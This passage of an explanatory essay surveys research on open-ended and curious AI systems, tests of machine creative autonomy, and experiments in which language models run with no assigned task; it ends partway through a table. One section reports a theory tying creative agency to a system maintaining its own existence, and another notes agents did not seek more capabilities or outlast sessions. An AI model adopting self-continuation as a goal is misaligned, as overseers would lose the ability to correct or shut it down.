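Suppose each picture uses every trick from the earlier pictures and adds one more. The observer's error for a picture is the number of its tricks she hasn't yet seen. After three pictures, her error is 7 for the tenth and 9 for the twelfth, so the sequence is novel. After five pictures, her error for the tenth has fallen to 5, so the sequence is also learnable.

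The coin-tossing program fails because, for someone who knows that the coin is fair, the average error stays the same however many pictures she has seen. Random dots fail for the same reason. The oscillator fails because her error drops to zero after one picture and stays there.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any real log, because a single uninformative picture would violate the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that tolerates a small probability of this. They also allow a system to be open-ended only up to some time horizon. For example, they call AdA, an agent that learned to solve a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world, open-ended for about a month, because its gains in new abilities began to level off after about that much training. A designer with a log of one night can at most show that her program was open-ended for that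 night.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on what the observer knows, as with the mouse, the student and the alien, and the answer can change over time for the same observer. Hughes and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. An average player would find its successive versions novel but would eventually be unable to learn from them. The answer also depends on what the observer counts as an error. A program that draws the same lighthouse in ever more inventive styles produces nothing new if the designer tries to predict only the subject of each picture, but it might be open-ended if she tries to predict the style.

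As with MEG, this dependence doesn't make the result arbitrary. People can test the claim for a given observer and measure of error, for example by recording how well human subjects predict a program's next outputs. Hughes and colleagues insist that nobody may choose the measure of error after looking at the system. An observer with enough freedom to choose could make any system pass, and it is wrong to choose a goal after seeing the behaviour for much the same reason.

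A system can be open-ended without choosing anything for itself. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, as open-ended to human players, although people wrote the rules of Go and chose winning as the aim. They also describe a person who reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. She may keep finding the articles surprising and instructive until her memory is full, but putting the articles in a good order doesn't make the encyclopedia autonomous.

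In 2024, Hughes and colleagues judged that *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that include language models, were not open-ended to any observer who could model their training data. A fixed set of data eventually stops surprising such an observer. The model may still seem open-ended to a person, because nobody can remember that much data. So if the designer keeps finding her program's pictures fresh, it may be because she has seen far fewer pictures than the model has.

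They noted two complications: developers periodically retrain models on new data, and a model can combine ideas from its context in new ways if something outside it checks the quality of the results. An agent with memory files and a way of testing its work is therefore harder to dismiss than the model inside it.

### Curiosity and self-chosen goals

Some researchers try to build systems that keep finding new things to learn. They mostly use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A simple way to make the agent explore is to reward it for prediction error, so that it seeks out whatever it can't yet predict. This works until the agent finds a source of noise, such as a television showing static. It can never learn to predict the next frame, so it can keep collecting reward forever by watching. Hughes and colleagues call this a "stochastic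 trap".

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner (2007) proposed rewarding a robot for *learning progress*, the rate at which its prediction errors fall. The difference is easy to see with some invented figures for three things a robot might watch:

| What the robot watches | Error last week | Error today | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
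| A toy it has mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new toy | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The robot watches the static when it is rewarded for error, but when it is rewarded for progress it plays with the new toy until it has little left to learn, then moves on. The reward for progress resembles the learnability condition, with the robot as its own observer. Hughes and colleagues use the term *proxy observer* for an observer inside the system whose judgements steer what the system produces next.

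A curious robot of this kind seeks out experiences but needn't have a goal such as stacking two blocks. Agents that are *autotelic*, in the machine-learning sense of Colas and colleagues, set themselves such goals. Each goal comes with its own measure of success, so the agent can score its attempts and learn from them. Learning progress can help it choose which goal to practise next. Suppose a drawing agent always succeeds at towers of thirty lines and never succeeds at towers of one line, but has improved from 20% to 50% at towers of nine. It will practise nine-line towers, because those are the only ones it is getting better at.

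A language model can write down goals in ordinary words, which makes such an agent much easier to build. Nachkov and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. At the start of each run, their software prompted the model to propose a task if the user had not supplied one. The agent then planned, wrote and ran code until it solved the task, and it could save notes in a file for later runs. The system prompt included instructions to be curious and explore its surroundings.

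The agent solved its chosen tasks very well but chose them without much imagination. Over repeated runs without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in the model's training data, so the agent's choices were defaults from training. An observer who knew a few programming textbooks would soon find little to learn from them. The agent explored its files only if the system prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. Larger and newer models may well do better, so these failures are weak evidence about agents in general.

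The agent's memory had a large effect on which tasks it chose. Sometimes it finished a task without recording it, then proposed the same task again in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task, what it had done and the result. An agent that always proposes the same task scores zero for self-determination, because an observer can predict the next task without knowing the last one. An agent that reads a list of its past tasks and avoids them scores higher, if the list counts as part of the agent. Better record-keeping could therefore raise the score considerably without improving the agent's ability to judge whether a task is worth doing.

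### Whose goals does a curious system pursue?

All these goals come from rules that people wrote. Engineers write the formula for learning progress. Nachkov and colleagues wrote the instruction to be curious, and they say that an agent's goals are always constrained by its implementation or system prompt, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". One might conclude that the goals belong to the designers.

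*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposes a reward called *empowerment*, which is meant to depend less on a designer's wishes and to avoid the need for a new reward for every task. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. A robot on an open floor that can step in four directions, and can tell the four results apart, has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four steps leave it where it is, so it can distinguish only three results and its empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner, even if its program has no rule about corners.

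Guckelsberger and Salge argue that autonomous agency requires a "truly intrinsic value function", and that empowerment is one because it is based on the agent's own body. It is intrinsic in that it depends only on what the agent can do and sense, but an engineer still chose to install it. If she had reversed its sign, the robot would have headed for the corner just as persistently.

The designer always influences the program's goals by choosing the reward, but some rewards determine those goals much more than others. If she rewards the program for drawing lighthouses, the fact that it draws one shows only that the reward worked. If she rewards it for learning progress instead, whether it practises drawing lighthouses depends on what it has found difficult and then improved at. If it does acquire the goal of drawing them this way, the goal is its own in at least Dung's sense, because its designer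 did not intentionally give it that goal.

A reward for learning progress is not the program's own in the stricter sense that Formosa and colleagues require. The philosopher Margaret Boden, as Albantakis summarises her, separates three aspects of autonomy: how far internal mechanisms shape a system's responses, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and whether it can modify them from within. A program that rewards itself for learning progress can do fairly well on the first two, since it builds up its own skills and goals, but it can't modify the reward. The lighthouse keeper's daughter could give up lighthouses for portraits, but an agent that learns only from a progress reward has no basis for deciding that an instructive activity isn't worth its time, because the reward measures only progress. The agent's inability to question its reward therefore limits its self-government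 more than the fact that somebody else wrote the reward.

The designer can test how much her reward determines what the program draws by running several copies with the same reward but different early experiences. If they all draw lighthouses, the cause is probably the reward, the training or the drawing software. If some draw lighthouses and others draw bridges, the difference may come from their early experiences or from chance. To distinguish between these, she would also need to run several copies with identical early experiences and check whether they draw the same subject more often than copies with different experiences do.

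## Tests of creative autonomy and the judgement of observers

Running several copies of a program can show what shaped its pictures, but a sceptic can still credit the pictures to the people who built the program. Researchers in *computational creativity*, the field that builds software to make art, music and stories, have proposed tests to settle such disputes. Ada Lovelace raised a version of the sceptic's objection in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing responded in 1950 by asking instead whether a machine could ever take us by surprise.

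### The Lovelace test

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test that demands more than surprise. They thought that Turing's own test, which a machine passes by conversing like a person, encourages programmers to trick the judges. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates their proposal, a system passes if it meets three conditions:

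1. It produces an output.
2. The output results from a process that the system can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The system's designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

Requiring repeatability doesn't exclude every accident. If a miscounting loop requests a thirteenth picture every night, the process is repeatable, and the lighthouse fails the test only because somebody could find the loop and explain it. A blog post, *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), quotes an example from Bringsjord and colleagues in which a factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and some designers see the result as the beginning of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues give the robot no credit, and the post asks who should get it instead, since nobody else built the thing. The designers are the best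 candidates, because they recognised that the mistake was worth keeping, while the robot would have fitted the tyre in the same way even if everybody had hated it.

According to a criticism that Riedl reports, no system can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. On this view, even a system that learns would fail, since someone could work out which data led to the output.

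Large models seem to weaken this criticism because their developers cannot explain most individual outputs in useful detail, but whether a large model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. The developer of the drawing program can log every calculation, and can replay the lighthouse stroke by stroke if she also saves the random numbers. She can also say in general terms that the model learned from many pictures of lighthouses. She probably can't say why it drew a lighthouse last night rather than a windmill. No program passes if a replay or a general account is enough, but if she has to explain the particular choice, almost everything a large model produces passes, including a misspelt caption and a wrong answer to a sum.

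The result also depends on how much the developer knows. If researchers invent a better way of reading a model's internal activity, a program that once passed the test could fail it without having changed. The test is now very weak evidence of autonomy, because programs that plainly lack self-government also produce output that nobody can explain.

Popular accounts sometimes make the test even easier to pass. Mind Matters (2025) describes it as requiring something the programmer "did not intend or foresee". The lighthouse passes that version, but so does almost every software bug. An earlier Mind Matters article, *Thinking Machines?* (2020), rightly distinguishes surprising results from creative ones.

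Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 test, drops the requirement that the maker be unable to explain the system's output. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and a set of constraints. In one example, a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The system passes if the evaluator agrees that its work meets the constraints, even if the work is bad. A referee can veto combinations that would be unrealistic for an average person. To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in each round until the system fails. If a system fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators, its score is 6.

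In 2014 Riedl thought no existing story generator could pass the test. Current language models can easily write the story about the talking cat, so the test has become a useful measure of how many demands a model can meet at once. But meeting other people's demands is almost the opposite of what the designer is looking for. The test can't be applied to her lighthouse, because nobody chose its type or constraints.

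### Judging one's own work

Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, expected sceptics to dismiss any creative program as an elaborate tool for expressing its programmer's creativity. His answer was to look at how the program judges work, its own and other people's. A program has *creative autonomy* if it meets three criteria:

- *Autonomous evaluation*: It can decide how much it likes a work without consulting a person or another machine while it decides. It may ask for opinions at other times, and its standards may originally come from its programmer.
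- *Autonomous change*: It starts and guides changes to its standards. Outside events may prompt a change, but nobody may tell it when to change or whether its new standards are acceptable. Nor may it simply apply a fixed rule to somebody else's standards.
- *Non-randomness*: Its judgements and changes are not purely random. It may still toss a coin to settle a conflict between two standards, or try out a random variation.

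Jennings wrote long before today's generators existed, but his criteria are easy to apply to them.

| Criterion | Image generator | Agent with memory files |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous evaluation | It fails if it only turns prompts into pictures. It passes if it includes a component that scores several drafts and keeps the best. | It passes if it compares its pictures with standards in its notes without asking anyone. |
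| Autonomous change | It fails, because its standards stay the same until the developer retrains it. | It passes if it rewrites those standards without instructions about when or how. |
| Non-randomness | It passes if it gives the same draft similar scores each time. | It passes if the same evidence leads to similar judgements and revisions. |

A text generator does somewhat better than an image generator on evaluation. It can criticise its own poem, though only when asked, and Jennings doesn't require a program to evaluate its work unprompted. It does badly on change, because if a user tells it that rhymes are childish and it starts rating free verse more highly, the user decided when and how its standards changed.

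The agent is the only one of these systems that could realistically meet all three criteria. Suppose the drawing program keeps a file of standards that begins with "towers should be upright". After three weeks it deletes this line, writes "a slight lean makes a tower look old", and starts discarding its upright towers. This would be much better evidence of self-government than an unrequested lighthouse. The designer should still check whether the system prompt contains an instruction to revise the notes, and whether a customer recently praised a leaning tower. She should also restore the program to its state before the revision and run it ten more times. If it makes ten unrelated revisions, the original one was probably due to chance.

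Even then, Jennings would be suspicious if only the designer ever commented on the pictures. A lone critic could give extreme and inconsistent ratings until the program's standards shifted, then stop when she liked the result. The program's taste would then be a "fun-house mirror" reflection of hers.

He therefore recommended putting the program among many critics and making it like some of them more than others. It would also remember works it was "proud" of. If a critic it liked turned against one of those works, the program could either accept that the work was bad or adopt a new standard by which it was still good. A program built to protect its "pride" would sometimes adopt a standard that none of its critics had given it.

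Jennings described this mechanism but did not build it, and he left open whether it would produce creative autonomy. However, a program with fifty critics may just be harder to predict than a program with one, not more autonomous. The wind controls a leaf both in gusts and in a steady breeze, even though gusts make the leaf's path harder to predict.

None of the three criteria concerns who requested a picture or what it was for. A program that draws only greeting cards, and only to order, could meet all three if it evaluated its cards by standards it revised on its own.

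### Turning creativity into a score

Moruzzi (2020), in *Measuring creativity*, also includes self-evaluation, as one of four features that she would use to measure the creativity of people, animals and machines:

C ∝ N + D + V + E

N is naivety, or how little experience the maker has with the task. D is the novelty and distance of the connections it makes between ideas, judged against what it already knows. V is the maker's ability to evaluate its own work, and E is its efficiency. Moruzzi suggests that people could score each feature from 1 to 10 and add up the scores, perhaps giving some features more weight.

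Moruzzi applies the scheme, without assigning numbers, to *creative adversarial networks*, which are image generators made of two competing neural networks. One produces pictures, and the other judges whether they look like art and what style they belong to. The first network succeeds when the second accepts a picture as art but can't identify its style. Researchers trained one such system on 81,449 paintings in 25 styles. Moruzzi rates it low on naivety because it never leaves the domain it learned from, but she credits it with autonomous evaluation because the judging network is part of the system.

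A critic could object that the programmers chose the goal of producing pictures in no recognisable style. Moruzzi suggests avoiding this objection by counting the programmers as part of the creative system. The enlarged system is more autonomous, but the designer wants to know how autonomous the program is on its own.

Adding up the feature scores can also rank aimless output above skilled work. Suppose a program that has never seen a picture scatters unrelated shapes over a canvas. An assessor might give it 10 for naivety, 9 for distant connections, 9 for efficiency and 1 for evaluation, a total of 29. An experienced painter with scores of 3, 6, 5 and 10 would get 24. Moruzzi could reply that the program doesn't qualify, because she treats creativity as a kind of problem-solving and scattered shapes solve no problem. But then the assessor has to decide whether the output was aimless before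 calculating the score.

The scheme's treatment of evaluation is its most useful part for the designer. Moruzzi looks for the ability to know when to stop, whatever the quality of the result. In an example she takes from the philosopher Berys Gaut, a chimpanzee brushes paint onto paper, and the trainer takes the paper away when it looks attractive. Left alone, the chimpanzee keeps adding paint until the picture is a mess. The lighthouse drawing may look finished only because the software allows 300 strokes. The designer can remove the limit and see whether the program still stops at a sensible point.

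### Asking a program "why?"

A program could judge its own work and still have no reason of its own to make any. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, imagine people questioning a creative program that must always tell the truth. Their main example is The Painting Fool, which Colton developed in the hope that people would one day take it seriously as an artist. At one exhibition it read newspaper articles, used them to simulate a mood, and painted visitors' portraits in a style that matched it.

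If a visitor asked the software why it had painted her in gloomy colours, it could truthfully cite an article it had read. If she asked why it had been reading the newspaper, it would have to reply that its programmer told it to. The reasons therefore lead back to the programmer, who wanted an interesting story behind the pictures so that the software would appear more creative. Later work had software generate its own colour preferences, which adds one good answer, but the visitor could still ask why it generated any preferences.

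Guckelsberger and colleagues think the questions can end only in something that matters to the system itself. Following an earlier framework by Froese and Ziemke, they argue that this must be the system's own continued existence. The system must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and adjust its behaviour when it gets too close to falling apart. Such a system will sometimes survive an unfamiliar threat by responding in a new way. They call this *adaptive creativity*, and on their account even very simple organisms have it.

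They think curiosity is not enough. They discuss a group of small robots that listen to one another's tunes and compose new ones when the available tunes are too familiar or too strange. The robots act on an internal reward, but it is unclear how a moderately novel tune helps a robot continue to exist.

Like other biological accounts of agency, this one may settle the matter by definition, since one could equally ask why a bacterium should want to survive. It also does not fit human artists well, since some neglect their health and income for their work. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that the gap between staying alive and making art is large. They hypothesise that more complex creativity might develop in systems that consistently move further from danger. They also agree that their conditions may not be sufficient for intentional agency.

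Other writers think creative work needs no purpose. Oliver Bown defines *generative creativity* as producing new patterns or behaviours, whether or not they benefit the system that produces them. According to Moruzzi, Gaut holds that not every creative process has to aim at a goal. This seems right about many human cases. Someone may play idly with a tune and realise only later that she has written a song, and Anscombe would let her say that she began for no particular reason.

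These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Guckelsberger and colleagues ask whether the work comes from the system's own concerns, while Bown's definition is about whether anything new appears. Frost on a window can form a new pattern without benefiting the window. If the lighthouse picture served no purpose, it could still count as creative in Bown's sense, but so could the frost, so this kind of creativity is not a sign of autonomy. For Guckelsberger and colleagues, the less useful the picture is to the program, the less reason there is to think the program drew it for itself.

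### Judging a system from its output

If the designer has only the finished pictures, she is treating the program as a *black box*, a device whose contents she can't inspect. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, explain why this is a poor way to assess autonomy. They worked through what would happen if someone applied measures such as Seth's to music, though they didn't measure any systems or propose a ready-made measure.

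Their best example is a tape player. It doesn't respond to the musicians playing along with it, and its past output predicts its future output better than their playing does, so a careless measurement would rate it as highly self-determined. The better remedy is to measure things the tape player doesn't control, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing, and how loudly. Another is to rule that a completely predictable system isn't autonomous, but a tape can be so long and varied that a listener would have to hear it several times before she could predict it.

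How autonomous a machine appears also depends on the period over which it is measured. A passenger's behaviour in a driverless car doesn't predict the car's speed from second to second, but the destinations she enters predict its location very well over an afternoon. Similarly, the drawing program might determine its own strokes while the designer's notes determine its subjects from week to week.

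Someone who doesn't know how a system works is likely to choose the wrong things to measure. Bown and Martin would prefer to give control of the system to a second program, which could reset it to an earlier state, fix its random numbers and vary its input. This would show how the system responds under different conditions. A musical instrument would respond strongly to whatever the player did, and a random generator wouldn't respond at all. A good musical agent would respond somewhat, and would keep adding variety when the other player was repetitive.

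Observers can misjudge a program's autonomy even when they can inspect its internals. Bown and Martin warn that a programmer could label parts of a program "goals" and "motivations", or divide the program so that one part seems autonomous in relation to another. They also don't think musicians should want as much autonomy as possible, since a system entirely free of influence would be no use in a band.

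### What onlookers see

People who judge a machine by watching or listening usually have even less information than a black-box measurement provides. Bown and Martin criticise musical versions of the Turing test in which listeners hear a piece and guess whether a computer composed it. The judge in Turing's original test could ask questions and follow up on suspicious answers, but these listeners can't. People also have little practice at detecting autonomy, because they take it for granted in other humans and so have never had to learn to recognise it in anything else.

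*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) quotes Margaret Boden's version of the Turing test for art, which a program passes if people can't distinguish its work from a human's or if they value it as highly. A good colour photocopier can pass by copying a painting. The test may be adequate for judging a picture's quality, but it provides almost no information about who or what decided to make the picture.

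Observers also see goals where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944), 34 people watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle, then wrote down what had happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. The shapes had no goals, although the experimenters had arranged their movements. A program that draws lighthouses and writes friendly notes about them can therefore easily seem to have intentions.

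The Painting Fool's exhibition took advantage of this tendency. The software displayed a commentary on how it had made each portrait, which let visitors imagine that it had intentions. Guckelsberger and colleagues report that unbiased observers consider many systems creative even though they don't act on goals of their own. They think people also make the opposite mistake of overlooking creativity in systems whose bodies and needs are very different from ours. For example, an organism's new way of escaping a threat may be valuable to the organism but seem unremarkable to us.

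What people know about the maker could sway their judgement either way. Runco, a creativity researcher who denies that AI can be authentically creative, complains that people who call it creative look at the output and ignore the process behind it. Colton, Pease and colleagues, in *On the Machine Condition and its Creative Expression*, expect people to find machine art inauthentic when it deals with very human subjects such as childbirth. They also wrote in 2020 that no system yet had the intentional autonomy that philosophers such as Boden consider essential to human creative practice.

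As a remedy, Colton and colleagues propose having machines make art about events in their own existence. For example, someone might spill coffee on a laptop running an art program. The program next runs on a desktop computer, detects the change of hardware, and later makes a picture about it. Colton and colleagues expect this to make the program seem more authentic and possibly more creative. The story would be true, and it might help people understand the technology. But it would improve people's impression of the program without making the program better able to assess or revise its standards.

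The designer could find out how much such stories influence people by showing the same picture of a lighthouse to three groups. She could tell one group that a customer ordered it, another that a faulty counter produced it, and the third that the program chose to draw it. If the third group rated the program as more autonomous than the others did, the difference would come from the story, because everyone saw the same picture.

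She would then need to vary the program while keeping the story the same. Suppose one program can revise its own standards, another can't, and both leave unrequested pictures with the same caption. If viewers rate the two programs as equally autonomous, their impressions, however strong, are not evidence of self-government. They might still be a good guide to how customers will treat the program. An expert can learn much more by resetting the program, changing its notes and running it again, but those tests would give the same results to someone who had no impression of the program.

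## Experiments that give language models no task

Several researchers have deliberately left a language model running with no assigned task, as the designer did by accident, and then read the log. Their models wrote text or code and drew no pictures, but the logs still show what models from different companies produce when nobody asks for anything in particular. The designer needs that comparison to judge how unusual her lighthouse is.

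### Agents told to do what they want

Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each agent's only tools were a database for notes and a way to message a human operator, who replied but did not normally start conversations. The system prompt gave the agent freedom, but it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore," so the agent could not do nothing.

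Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The agent built projects in seven runs, experimented on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
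| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent began by recalling how ants find food. It then invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It reread its notes first instead, so it declared the prediction false and designed a looser one. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced, then applied it to itself.

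GPT-5, o3 and Opus never departed from their patterns, but they had only three runs each. A model that produced one pattern only 70% of the time would still show it in all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Szeider also set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, at or near zero, so repeated runs of a model should resemble one another. But Grok produced all three patterns at zero, so a low temperature does not guarantee a single pattern.

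The operator may have influenced some runs as well. He told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. On average, Opus agents sent him 7.7 messages per run and o3 agents sent 0.7, so Opus, the most philosophical model, also had far more human conversation to respond to.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is weak evidence that they accepted their limits, since the set-up gave them little reason to object.

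### Models that rate each other's experience

Szeider also had the models rate the finished runs for signs of experience, on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (as rich as a mature human's). He replaced the model behind each agent after the tenth cycle and asked the new model for an honest report about itself, so the new model was treating another model's history as its own past. Each of the six models rated all 18 histories, which produced 108 ratings.

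The raters agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5 gave Gemini's histories an average of 1.0, while Gemini gave the same histories 8.3. But five of the six raters gave Sonnet's histories their highest or joint-highest average score. The raters may have largely agreed on which histories sounded most like the work of something with experiences, but differed widely on how high a score that deserved.

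The ratings are therefore poor evidence about whether any agent experienced anything. They may mostly reflect how each company trains its models to talk about themselves, though prompts also matter. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompts that keep a model focused on its own processing reliably produce reports of experience from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Szeider's prompt told each agent that it existed in cycles and was writing private notes to itself, which could easily have had a similar effect.

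### Agents that have to set themselves a task

The agent built by Nachkov and colleagues kept choosing textbook programming exercises. Their software required it to set itself a task before any work began, so the fact that it did so is no evidence of initiative, although its choice of task might be.

When nobody intervened, the agent kept returning to exercises such as calculators and leap-year checkers. A single user request for something more novel was enough to change its next task, but the agent didn't save the comment, so the effect soon wore off.

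*Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes an informal version of the experiment with more capable agents. Ou gave an agent an empty computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. For 42 rounds, the agent set a goal, carried it out, restarted, and chose its next goal from what it found on the machine. Anthropic's Claude built the Game of Life, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. When Ou repeated the experiment several times on fresh machines, each agent returned to its own theme, although Claude sometimes wrote in Python and sometimes in C or Go.

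Ou interprets these choices as training defaults, which he calls priors. This explains Codex's choices well, because to-do apps are a standard exercise in programming tutorials. The Game of Life is a familiar but less common exercise, and Ou suggests that training may have inclined Claude towards self-organising systems. One of Szeider's Opus agents also turned to the Game of Life while thinking about how simple rules can produce complicated behaviour.

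Ou's agents were more sensitive to instructions than their fixed themes suggest. Left alone, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. Ou then gave it a one-sentence instruction to spend about 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on exploring. Claude kept the same theme, which the instruction didn't mention, but went deeper into the mathematics instead of adding features.

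### Models given almost nothing

Ou's agents still had an instruction and a computer. Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models much less in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They wrote 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks, and had 16 openly available models continue them. They also left out the *chat template*, the formatting that marks the user's message and where the assistant's reply should begin. Without it, a model continues the text. Each model produced 16,000 samples, 256,000 in total, and another language model labelled them by topic.

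The samples covered more than a hundred topics, but each family of models had its own leanings:

- OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%.
- Meta's Llama models wrote literature most often (9.1%), and also favoured psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%).
- DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6% of samples, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.
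- Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, complete with the possible answers.

Some samples broke down into repetition. Kwon and Zou counted a sample as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. This happened in 6.8% of samples overall, 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. Once the repetition began, it almost always continued until the model reached its length limit. GPT-OSS often repeated the symbols that mark a block of code, while Qwen tended to repeat polite closings such as "let me know".

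These leanings seem to come from training, so it would be odd to call them the models' interests. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes exam questions because its training data contained many of them. The larger and smaller GPT-OSS models had almost the same mix of topics (a similarity of 0.94 out of 1), as one would expect if the mix came from shared training. The leanings also did not track ability. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but it is not necessarily worse at legal tests than the other models.

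When Kwon and Zou restored the chat template and gave models the opening "Let's think step by step", the models often asked the user what to think about. The same model might therefore write a page of mathematics or ask for instructions, depending on whether the prompt uses the chat template, even though the template calls for neither.

### Claude talking to itself

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and risks, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given prompts as open as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness"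 appeared about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls his surprise that every conversation seemed to follow such a similar path.

Anthropic had not deliberately trained Claude to do this. The blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a slight bias builds up as the copies reply to each other. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and a character like that talks a little more about consciousness than most. If every message were 10% more spiritual than the one before it, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as spiritual as the opening message (1.1³⁰ ≈ 17.4). If this explanation is right,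 the final state comes mostly from the repeated exchange, and a designer who saw only the last message would greatly overestimate the original bias.

Anthropic's own variation on the experiment supports this. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before reaching the bliss. The bliss therefore usually depended on the copies being unable to end the conversation.

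Claude also reached this state in about 13% of test conversations in which it had a specific task or role, so the loop does not fully explain it. But those conversations lasted up to 50 turns, so a slight bias had time to build up in them too.

Later models settle into other states. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests on seven Claude models, gives approximate figures from 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether the copies were merely performing (46%), and Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%). Of Opus 4.1's conversations, 32% ended in bliss, but none of the newer models' conversations did. Those between copies of Opus 4.6 usually dwindled to single emojis. Those between copies of Mythos Preview most often ended in a coherent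 but circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking, when the software gave them no way to stop.

Anthropic also tested how Mythos Preview responds when a user repeatedly sends "hi". After about seven turns of confused replies, it began writing stories, fun facts or newsletters. These grew more elaborate for 50 to 100 turns, and then the replies shrank to emojis. The user didn't request the stories, but each "hi" required a reply.

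In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models from six companies talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, and several reached bliss. Because bliss is not peculiar to Claude, it seems less like a matter of Claude's character. Training on similar human writing, or the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking, could explain why different companies' models reach it.

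Other end states do seem to belong to particular models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Debating is a task, so this is not evidence about idle models, but it allowed better controls. Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. When copies of one model debated each other, their messages started close to those of other models, then drifted to a region of their own. The same drift occurred in repeated runs, and when Ko and Geiping replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with a neutral one. When two different models debated, each pulled the other towards its own region, though Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly and GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved.

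### Where the novelty comes from

The loops considered so far tend to end in sameness, but some of them produce text that looks inventive along the way. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) asked where that novelty comes from. He used *base models*, which have been through the first stage of training but have not learned to follow instructions. Each model received one sentence of a story and had to continue it for 4,500 tokens, because his software blocked the marker that normally ends a text. Another language model then rated short passages for surprise on a scale from 0 to 10.

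The stories collapsed within a few hundred tokens. One became the answer key to an English exam, and another became two thousand tokens of "Highly recommended." Ono Filho then added two simple mechanisms. The first made a word less likely the more often it had appeared recently, and the second inserted the start of a new sentence every 150 tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,". After one such interruption, a story about a baker counting loaves became a story about an old woman and her strangely ill cat.

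| What the software did | Average surprise |
|---|---|
| Nothing except keep the model writing | 0.45 |
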